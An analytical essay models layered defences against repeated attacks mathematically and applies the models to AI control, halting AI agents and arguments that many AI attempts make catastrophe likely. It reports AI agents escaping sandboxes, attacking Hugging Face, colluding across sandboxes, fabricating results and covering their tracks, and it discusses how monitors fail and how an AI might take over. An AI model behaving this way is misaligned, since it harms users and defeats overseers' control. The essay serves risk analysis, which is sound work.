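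If an attacker who is caught loses all progress, then for k such barriers q is a^k and P is 1 − (1 − a^k)^N, the same formula as for equal, independent barriers but with a in place of p. Detection can therefore restore much of the protection that is lost when attackers keep their progress.

*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) models cyberattacks in the same way, with a chance at each step of advancing, staying put or being detected. In that model a successful try can also be detected, so the attacker advances with probability p(1 − d), and a becomes p(1 − d)/(p + d − pd).

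### Checking Lohn's fifteen barriers

Lohn's 2025 paper models the detection of attackers who learn. In its main example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 barriers with p = 0.05 and d = 0.05. Attackers don't share progress, and when one is caught, the defender repairs everything that attacker has broken.

An attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before passing a barrier, which is 19 times here. Lohn calculates the chance of going unnoticed through 19 failures as 0.95^19, or 0.38. Passing all 15 barriers involves 285 failures, and the chance of going unnoticed through all of them is 0.95^285, or about 4.5 in 10 million. With 100,000 attackers, P is 4.4%, which Lohn reports as less than 5%.

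The figure of 19 failures is an average, and treating every attacker as average understates the chance of going unnoticed. One attacker in twenty passes a barrier on the first try and gives the defender nothing to notice, while another one in twenty fails at least 58 times. Each failure below the average raises the chance of going unnoticed by more than each failure above it lowers that chance. If half the attackers failed zero times and half failed 38 times, the average would still be 19, but the chance of going unnoticed would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95^38, or 0.57 instead of 0.38.

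The formula for a allows for this variation. The figures below are our own calculation from Lohn's inputs:

- Chance of passing one barrier unseen: 0.05/(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.0025) = 0.05/0.0975 = 0.5128
- Chance of passing all 15: 0.5128^15 = 0.0000446, or 1 in 22,000
- Expected successes among 100,000 attackers: 4.46
- P = 1 − (1 − 0.0000446)^100,000 = 98.8%

If only failed tries can raise the alarm, a breach is almost certain. If successful tries can raise it too, an attacker's chance of passing each barrier undetected is 0.0475/0.0975 = 0.4872, the expected number of successful attackers is 2.07, and the probability of at least one breach is 87%. The attackers who get through are mostly those lucky enough to fail less often. Under the first assumption, they average 139 failures, less than half of the 285 in Lohn's formula.

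Lohn cites Jensen's inequality to show that using the average p for every barrier is cautious. By the same theorem, using the average number of failures understates the chance of going unnoticed. That chance falls along a curve that flattens out as failures increase, so its average is always higher than its value at the average number of failures.

Lohn's main conclusion survives, because the number of barriers needed still grows only with the logarithm of the number of attackers. To keep P at or below 5% with p = d = 0.05, a defender needs:

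| Attackers (N) | Barriers by Lohn's formula | Barriers after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 11 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 22 |
| 1 million | 18 | 26 |
| 1 billion | 25 | 36 |

Each tenfold increase in attackers requires about 3.4 additional barriers rather than 2.4. Fifteen barriers are enough for about 1,150 attackers, roughly a hundredth of the number in Lohn's example.

Lohn's claim about the value of improving the defences holds up much less well. According to the paper, doubling the number of barriers, the detection rate or the average number of tries per barrier would cut P from 5% to about one in 100 million.

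| Change to the 15 barriers | P by Lohn's formula | P after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| d doubled to 0.10 | about 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| p halved to 0.025 | about 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| Barriers doubled to 30 | about 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

In Lohn's approximation, the three improvements are interchangeable because P depends on them only through the product of k, d and 1/p. In fact, doubling the number of barriers helps far more than doubling d, because it squares q, while doubling d only lowers the chance of passing each barrier from about a half to about a third.

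The two formulas nearly agree when detection is much rarer than success. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.005, keeping P at 5% against 100,000 attackers takes 153 barriers by Lohn's formula and 160 by the corrected one. The error matters most for defenders with good detection, who would conclude from Lohn's formula that they need very few barriers.

Both versions assume that d stays fixed. Lohn notes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. In the example, an attacker who halves d in this way without lowering p becomes about 66 times as likely to get through all 15 barriers.

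### Limits on tries

A defender can also cap the number of tries. The system then only has to count failures, not judge who is an attacker. If each of Lohn's 100,000 attackers got at most five tries at each barrier, the chance of passing one barrier would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%, and P for 15 barriers would be about 1 in 48,000, even with no other detection.

The login rules from NIST, the US standards agency, require a system to disable a password or device after at most 100 consecutive failures. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring locked accounts. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code have a one in 10,000 chance of including the right one.

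A limit of 100 guesses per account protects a single account well but doesn't adequately protect a large company. An attacker who has stolen 10,000 passwords and needs only the codes can make 100 guesses on each account. The expected number of successes is one, and the probability of at least one success is 63%. To stop this attacker, the company has to count failures across all accounts.

NIST also recommends ignoring earlier failures once the real user logs in, so that attackers can't easily lock people out. If the user logs in every day, an attacker can therefore make almost 100 guesses a day without reaching the limit, which gives about a 1 in 28 chance of success over a year. Limits that only slow guessing, such as a delay after each failure, avoid some lockouts but give a patient attacker more tries.

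### Repairs that shut out other attackers

In Lohn's model, a repair affects only the attacker who was caught. Lohn points out that a real repair, such as a new password or a patched program, often also stops everyone else who had found the old weakness. In this respect, the corrected P of 99% is too high.

Repairing a shared flaw can greatly reduce P. Suppose a single flaw lets attackers in, with p = d = 0.05 as before, and the first detection leads to a permanent repair. An attacker must then succeed before any attacker is detected, so P is 51% whether there are ten attackers or ten million. Without the shared repair, P would be 99.9% with just ten attackers.

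But new flaws keep appearing, and a defender has to find them as well as fix them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that attract more and more attackers until the defender finds and patches them. When the defender has a fixed budget for finding and patching, balancing the two minimises the expected number of exploits. It also lets the defender withstand faster growth in attackers before the number of exploits grows out of control.

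A fast response matters most when attacks spread from one victim to the next. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) cites a simulation in which patching had to begin before 5% of vulnerable machines were infected to have any chance of limiting infections to half of them.

In practice, repairs often start too late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. On average, attackers began exploiting a flaw about seven days before its patch came out. Some intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. Lohn assumes that the logs show which barriers the attacker broke, but a company whose logs have expired may expel the intruder without closing the way they got in.

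Constant repair has another weakness when attackers benefit from one another's work. Lohn's 2019 paper considers an attacker who breaks barriers at a steady rate while the defender finds and repairs them. If the attacker breaks one a day and each repair takes ten days, the number of broken barriers levels off at ten, so Lohn suggests that more than ten barriers would be enough. But ten is again an average, and if the breaks come at random times, an attacker with plenty of barriers to work on would have eleven or more broken at once 42% of the time. If a hundred attackers each break one a day and every break helps them all, the average rises to 1,000. Lohn compares constant repair to whack-a-mole and calls it untenable against many attackers.

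### Halting everything after one alarm

Someone who runs all the attempts, as an AI developer does with its own agents, can take the stronger step of stopping every attempt when one sets off an alarm.

In Lohn's example, this would lower P from 99% to at most 1 in 22,000, the chance that a single attacker passes all 15 barriers unnoticed. The number of agents no longer raises the risk, because every additional agent is also another possible source of the alarm that stops them all. Even agents that share all their progress can do no better, since they still have to win 15 races in a row against the first alarm. (This assumes that the halt is immediate and complete, and that each try has the same independent chance of detection.)

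But no developer will stay halted forever. If every restart sends the agents back to the first barrier, N becomes the number of restarts. P is then about 0.4% after 100 restarts and reaches 5% after about 1,150. The risk grows faster if the agents keep some progress through a restart, for example in online accounts that nobody has closed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a halt of this kind after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its leading models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Some work restarted under new controls, and some needed further changes first. A halt can therefore lower both N and the value of p for later attempts.

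False alarms limit how often a company can halt everything. If one task in 100,000 sets off a false alarm and a company runs a million tasks a day, halting everything each time would mean ten shutdowns a day. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause only the activity that caused the alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the monitored models.

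### Alarms that come too late

The detection probability d counts only detections that lead to a stop in time. Security planners at nuclear sites have long used the same criterion. *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, from a 2007 Sandia National Laboratories training course, requires that guards have time to assess an alarm, respond and interrupt the intruders before they finish. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) provides a method for estimating the chance of interrupting a given sequence of actions, using a programmable pocket calculator.

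Suppose a thief needs ten more minutes to finish on reaching the fence, seven on reaching the door and four on reaching the vault. Each place has a sensor that detects the thief half the time, and guards arrive six minutes after an alarm. The chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, but an alarm at the vault comes too late. The chance of an alarm early enough for the guards to stop the thief is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. If the guards take eight minutes, only the fence sensor helps, and the chance falls to 50%. A perfect sensor at the vault would not raise either the 75% or the 50%.

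Real times vary around these figures. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, also at Sandia, describe the traditional method as adding up the time for each task "with little regard to uncertainty". A thief expected to take seven minutes may take five, and then guards who arrive in six are too late. Relying on expected times is similar to the mistake of planning for the average number of tries.

An AI agent can keep running long after monitoring detects a problem. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet in September 2026. Monitoring raised the alarm within minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

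OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself goes down. But the 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, and under the rules OpenAI published in August, staff could spend up to 30 minutes deciding whether an alert was false. If 1,000 agents each made one attempt a minute, they would make 30,000 attempts in those 30 minutes.

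Outside the laboratories, detection is often slower. Kutscher reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for a median of 14 days. For espionage, and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days. If the chance of detection is the same every day, these figures imply a d of about 4.8% and 0.6% per day. If intruders must pass 15 barriers in turn, with a 5% chance each day of passing the one they face, about 1 in 17,000 would get through at the first rate and more than one in five at the second. The true detection rates are probably lower, since the data don't include intruders who were never found.

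Some attackers also leave very little time between the first sign of a break-in and the serious attack. Criminals who break into networks often pass their access to another group, and the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models layers of detection in which any layer can raise the alarm, and includes both false alarms and the limited number of alerts that human analysts can review. Extra layers can make detection worse if they produce too many false alarms. Suppose each layer flags half of all attacks and 1% of 100,000 harmless events a day, and the analysts can review 1,000 alerts a day. One layer produces about 1,000 false alarms, so the analysts can review nearly all the alerts and catch about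 half the attacks. Five independent layers flag 97% of attacks but produce about 4,900 false alarms. Analysts who pick alerts at random then review only about a fifth of them and catch about 20% of attacks. They would catch more attacks by starting with events that several layers had flagged, or by having AI do some of the reviewing.

### Attackers who choose when to try

Detection can also deter attempts. In *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack pays only if its expected reward exceeds its cost, so attacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of being blocked reaches 1 − cost/reward. If an attempt costs $100 and success brings $1,000, blocking 90% of attempts is enough. If AI cuts the cost to $1, the defender has to block 99.9%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that attackers will accept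 repeated failures when attempts are cheap, because a few successes cover the cost of the failures.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models an attacker who chooses how much effort to spend on finding a flaw before the defender does. The attacker gives up once the defender's search rate multiplied by its repair rate exceeds a threshold. At a quarter of that threshold, the attacker finds the flaw first half the time, and at 81% of it, a tenth of the time. The threshold is inversely proportional to the cost of the attacker's search. If AI made searching ten times cheaper for attackers alone, the defender would have to both search and repair about three times as fast to deter them.

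Deterrence lowers N, but the remaining attempts are likely to be more dangerous. Suppose a site's guards stop 99% of intruders on a normal night, but on one night in a hundred they are short-staffed and stop only 10%. Intruders who come on random nights succeed 1.9% of the time. An intruder who knows the guards' schedule waits for a short-staffed night and succeeds 90% of the time. If deterrence leaves only that intruder, the site may see just one attempt in a year, and its record of stopping 98% of intruders is almost useless for predicting the outcome.

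Kutscher reports that espionage groups deliberately target routers and other network devices that usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. An average detection probability d for the whole network would greatly overstate the chance of catching them there.

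## The argument that many attempts make AI catastrophe likely

Some people expect an AI catastrophe because there will be so many AI systems, with so many chances to do harm, that one of them will eventually succeed. This argument has five premises:

1. There will be very many attempts.
2. Each attempt has a chance of success above zero.
3. The attempts are independent enough for their chances to accumulate.
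4. The chance per attempt does not fall fast enough to offset the number of attempts.
5. One success is enough.

As worded, the first two premises are too vague to support the conclusion. For example, a billion attempts are very many, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of success per attempt is above zero, but together they give a P of only 0.1%.

### Very many attempts

There will be a lot of AI agents. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They base this on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production. Slow data centre construction could delay the arrival of these agents.

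But most agents will be writing code or answering customers, not making attempts. If 100 million agents are running and one in ten million makes an attempt each year, N, the number of attempts per year, is 10.

The share of agents that will try to cause a catastrophe is hard to estimate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, such as by escaping from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), making up results or covering their tracks. But we can't calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents did, and an agent that makes up a result is not trying to cause a catastrophe.

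Counts of model failures have a similar problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents. The researchers collected 9,000 answers from each model to the same 90 prompts. The difference in failure rates between models depended on the definition of failure, since the broader definitions included gibberish. A developer could therefore expect thousands of failures but no dangerous ones.

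### A chance above zero

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that every security system will eventually fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* offers some support for this, since a model that usually refuses a question can sometimes give useful instructions when someone asks repeatedly. People often go further and say that any risk above zero becomes certain in time.

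That is true of a constant risk in independent years. A risk of 1% a year gives

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

in a century, and 99.996% in a thousand years. But suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every year. The yearly risks then add up to

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

and P can never exceed the sum of the separate risks. The total risk stays below 2% for ever.

If the yearly risks are independent and none is 100%, catastrophe is certain in the long run exactly when the risks add up without limit. Let r be the risk in one year. Since 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), the chance of having survived up to a given year is at most e^(−sum of the risks so far), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some year add up to less than a half, so the chance of surviving all the years after it is more than a half. There is also some chance of surviving the years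 before that, because there are finitely many of them and none has a risk of 100%. *You must on average be improving to not guarantee failure* presents a finite sum only as enough to avoid certain failure, but it is also necessary, because an infinite sum makes failure certain.

Catastrophe can be certain even if the risk per period shrinks towards zero. The same post gives the example of a risk of 10% per period for ten periods, 1% for the next hundred, 0.1% for the next thousand, and so on. The chance of getting through each stretch is about 35% to 37%, so the chance of getting through infinitely many of them is zero.

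"In time" can also mean an extremely long time. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Yet P is only about 13% after a million years and takes roughly 10^30 years to reach 50%.

A different objection is that nearly perfect alignment, where AI systems almost always act as people intend, may be good enough. Großmann (2026) replies in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that even very rare failures add up over millions of uses. These failures can also spread when AI systems copy themselves, and competition may favour the behaviour that causes them.

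Großmann is right that failures accumulate, but it doesn't follow that catastrophe is likely. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses, and one failure in a billion causes a catastrophe. A trillion uses would then produce about a million failures and about a 0.1% probability of catastrophe. The point about spreading is more worrying, because spreading could make each failure much more likely to end in catastrophe.

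### Independent enough

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that humanity would have to survive many somewhat independent dangers over thousands of years, from different AI systems in different places under different kinds of oversight. They write that small risks tend to accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated.

This is too strong, because risk also stops accumulating when attempts share an unknown q. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* gives an example in which tails means catastrophe, and we are equally likely to have a fair coin or one that always lands heads. The chance of ever seeing tails can't exceed 50%, even though the flips are not perfectly correlated.

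Counting AI agents also overstates the number of independent attempts. For example, investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found that hundreds of agents in separate sandboxes had worked together on the Hugging Face attack.

Defenders of the argument can accept this and count attempts differently. If all copies of a model succeed or fail together, each new model is one attempt. Five leading models a year for ten years make 50 attempts. If each independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, P would be 39.5%. But this version relies on the 1% figure instead of the millions of agents, and 1% is a far stronger claim than "above zero".

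### Whether safety can keep up

When the number of attempts grows, the yearly risk depends on how fast q falls relative to that growth. Suppose the expected number of successes is 0.01 in the first year, and attempts then double every year.

| Chance per attempt (q) | Expected successes per year | P over 10 years | P over 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | Double | 99.996% | almost 100% |
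| Halves every year | Stay at 0.01 | 9.5% | 26% |
| Falls to a quarter every year | Halve | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Safety therefore has to keep improving faster than the attempts multiply. This may be easier than it sounds. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, imagines someone who stores data on hard drives, adds one drive every year and replaces any that fail. If each drive independently has a 50% chance of failing each year, the data have a 29% chance of surviving forever. Most of the danger comes in the first few years, when there are few drives.

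The same calculation applies to a defender who each year faces one attempt and adds one barrier with p = 0.5. If the defender starts with seven barriers instead of one, the total risk over all time is below 1.6%.

Eubanks also explains that if there is any constant chance of losing every drive at once, for example to a giant comet, the data are certain to be lost eventually. A shared risk of just 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of loss in a thousand years, however many drives there are.

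Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI will help make AI safe enough for the risk to be vanishingly small by the time systems are powerful enough to destroy humanity. They argue that safety and capability will progress unevenly, so from time to time a new capability will appear that existing safeguards don't cover. Over a long enough future, they argue, the risk from these periods will accumulate. They also expect developers to keep giving up some control in exchange for more power.

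Suppose a dangerous period comes once a decade and carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each time. The probability of catastrophe is then 18% over a century and 87% over a thousand years. If each period instead carries half the risk of the one before, the probability stays below 4% however many periods there are. The argument by Cappelen and colleagues therefore depends on later periods remaining nearly as dangerous as earlier ones. Their reason for expecting this is that AI systems will keep getting more powerful, but defences may improve too. Their time frame is also a few thousand years, so their argument gives much less reason to expect a catastrophe this century.

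Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk is 20% in this century and in every later one, humanity can expect to last only about five centuries, so there is less future to gain by surviving this one. The case is stronger if the risk later falls sharply, as people who believe humanity is in a "time of perils" expect. Premise four is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that preventing catastrophe now matters enormously for distant generations.

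### Whether one success is enough

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that the safety of superintelligent AI requires preventing every successful attack, whereas ordinary cybersecurity aims to reduce their number. They argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

Some harms do need only one success. Once a thief has published the design of a weapon, nobody can take it back. Other harms need several successes together, or leave time to recover after the first. If a catastrophe needs at least m successes among N independent attempts, its probability is 1 minus the chance of getting fewer than m. When N is large and q is small, this is approximately

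P ≈ 1 − e^(−Nq) × (1 + Nq + (Nq)²/2! + … + (Nq)^(m−1)/(m−1)!)

(The exact chance of j successes is C(N, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(N−j), where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of N.)

Suppose a national blackout requires at least five substations to be out of action at the same time. Attackers disable one a month on average, at random times, and each repair takes a month. On average, one substation is out at any moment. Putting 1 in place of Nq gives the chance that at least five are out:

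1 − e^(−1) × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) = 0.37%

The speed of repair makes an enormous difference:

| Repair time | Average number out | Chance that at least one is out | Chance that at least five are out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | 0.23 | 21% | 1 in 225,000 |
| 1 month | 1 | 63% | 0.37% |
| 3 months | 3 | 95% | 18% |

These are the chances at a given moment. The chance that five are out together at some point over several years is higher.

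A harm that needs several successes is also more sensitive to the number of attempts. When Nq is well below one, P is about (Nq)^m/m!. Doubling the number of attempts therefore about doubles the risk of a harm that needs one success, but multiplies the risk of a harm that needs five by about 32.

Both the formula and the table assume independence. If all the substations ran the same faulty software, discovering one flaw could be enough to disable them all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disturbances can make one another worse. For example, a power failure may disrupt communications, which slows repairs. A society might then fail to cope with several disturbances at once even if it could have handled each separately.

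Of all the harms AI might cause, extinction may be the least likely to follow from a single successful attempt. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, describes a study of whether AI could kill everyone. The team concluded that exploding all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would have to be killed separately. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could heat the planet enough to make it uninhabitable, but somebody would have to produce them without being stopped.

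Vermeer says none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating without human support as society collapsed. In the formula, these are four barriers within one attempt, and the last stage may require many separate successes.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI doesn't have to kill everyone to take control. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any means it chose, without needing to hurry.

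The reply is a good objection to treating the survival of a few people as a recovery, but it doesn't show that a single success would give an AI control. The Netherlands surrendered after several days of invasion, and an AI might also need many successes before people stopped resisting. The reply doesn't explain in detail how an AI would reach that point.

If a catastrophe takes several successes, the first may serve as a warning. Suppose it takes two successes, and the expected number over some period is one. P is then 26%, but it falls below 4% if governments respond to the first success by immediately stopping nine in ten of the remaining attempts.

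It is unclear whether governments would respond like this. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could lead to a ban on more powerful AI, and suggest that safety advocates prepare to use accidents to push for one. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence), Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, calls it a major warning shot but thinks it might be the last one we get.

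### Many ways to fail

All these premises concern attempts to cause harm, but *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022) starts from what humanity has to do to survive. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Nate Soares, the AI researcher who posts as So8res, puts the chance that misaligned AGI ruins humanity within our lifetimes above 90%, because so many things have to go right to avoid it.

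A leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. It also has to tell real solutions from fake ones and keep its technology from leaking to less careful groups. Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Here humanity makes one attempt at safety, and failing at any one of these barriers may be enough for ruin.

One reply is that the chance of survival depends on how likely each condition is to be met, as well as on how many there are. Ten conditions that each have a 99% chance of being met, given the earlier ones, leave a 90% chance of survival, while three conditions at 46% each leave less than 10%. Anyone can make survival look unlikely by listing more conditions, as in the multiple stage fallacy.

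Soares already accepts that the conditions are correlated, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities, and that good technical solutions might make up for poor coordination. He attributes much of the correlation to humanity's competence, since a world able to solve one of these problems is probably better at solving the others.

To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet each of twelve conditions with probability 95%. Otherwise it meets each with probability 50%. The chance of survival is

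0.1 × 0.95^12 + 0.9 × 0.5^12 = 5.4%

Cutting the list to six conditions raises this only to 8.8%, while doubling the chance of competence to 20% raises it to 10.8%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about competence. Soares's evidence includes the US government's early response to COVID-19, which is a reason for pessimism but hardly enough to justify confidence above 90%.

A commenter, titotal, points out that the post also leaves out a barrier by assuming that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence leaves much room for improvement. The AI system AlphaGo Zero surpassed 2,500 years of human play at the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger calls this a strong hint, not a proof. Go has fixed rules and needs no laboratories or human helpers, so a system might be superhuman at it and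 still struggle with the barriers that Vermeer describes.

### Saved by at least one barrier

Cappelen and colleagues divide the ways humanity could survive into four "survival stories":

- *Technical plateau*: scientific difficulties stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI emerges, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
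- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity survives if at least one of these comes true. The whole future of AI is a single attempt with four barriers, where p is the chance that a story fails given that the earlier ones have failed. Defining p this way avoids the error of multiplying separately judged probabilities. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true, the probability of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. The probability of destruction is 66% if each story's chance is 10%, and one in 10,000 if each story's chance is 90%.

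They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because getting below that takes considerable confidence in the survival stories. To bring the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must also give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75%. Two of their other comparisons are wrong. Their optimist gives humanity a 99.99% chance of survival and their pessimist gives it 34%, which differ by a factor of about three. The factor of 6,561 that they report is the ratio between the chances of destruction. And if each story has a 5% to 25% chance, the risk runs from 32% to 81%, not from 24% as they say.

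The model has only one attempt, but the oversight barrier contains many, because the barrier fails if any of a huge number of AI systems gets past its overseers over thousands of years. The argument from many attempts therefore supports a high p for this barrier, but it does not directly apply to a technical plateau.

In a comment on the paper, Dung describes a survival story that fits the scheme poorly. Many extremely powerful AI systems might exist, some of them beyond human control, but none could take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight, but Dung finds it atypical, since people may not be overseeing anything. In this story, more AI systems don't simply mean more danger, because each system that could attempt a takeover is also a barrier to the rest, provided that they don't work together.

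Leaving out such a story makes the estimated risk too high. If it had a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four had failed, the 6.25% would fall to 5%. Dung argues that adding a category for "everything else" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of possibilities they haven't thought of.

The more traditional method is to list ways AI could destroy humanity and add up their probabilities, without counting the same disaster twice. The estimate is too low if the list leaves one out. Dung therefore treats survival stories as giving an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories as giving a lower bound, and recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

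Neither figure is a bound unless the probabilities behind it are correct. Someone who overlooks one survival story but is too confident in another could still underestimate the risk. But comparing the two figures is a useful check. In Bates's survey, the average answers for six steps to an AI takeover multiply to 18.7%, which would be a lower bound. The four survival stories at 50% each give an upper bound of 6.25%. The two can't both be right if both sets of numbers are for the same danger.
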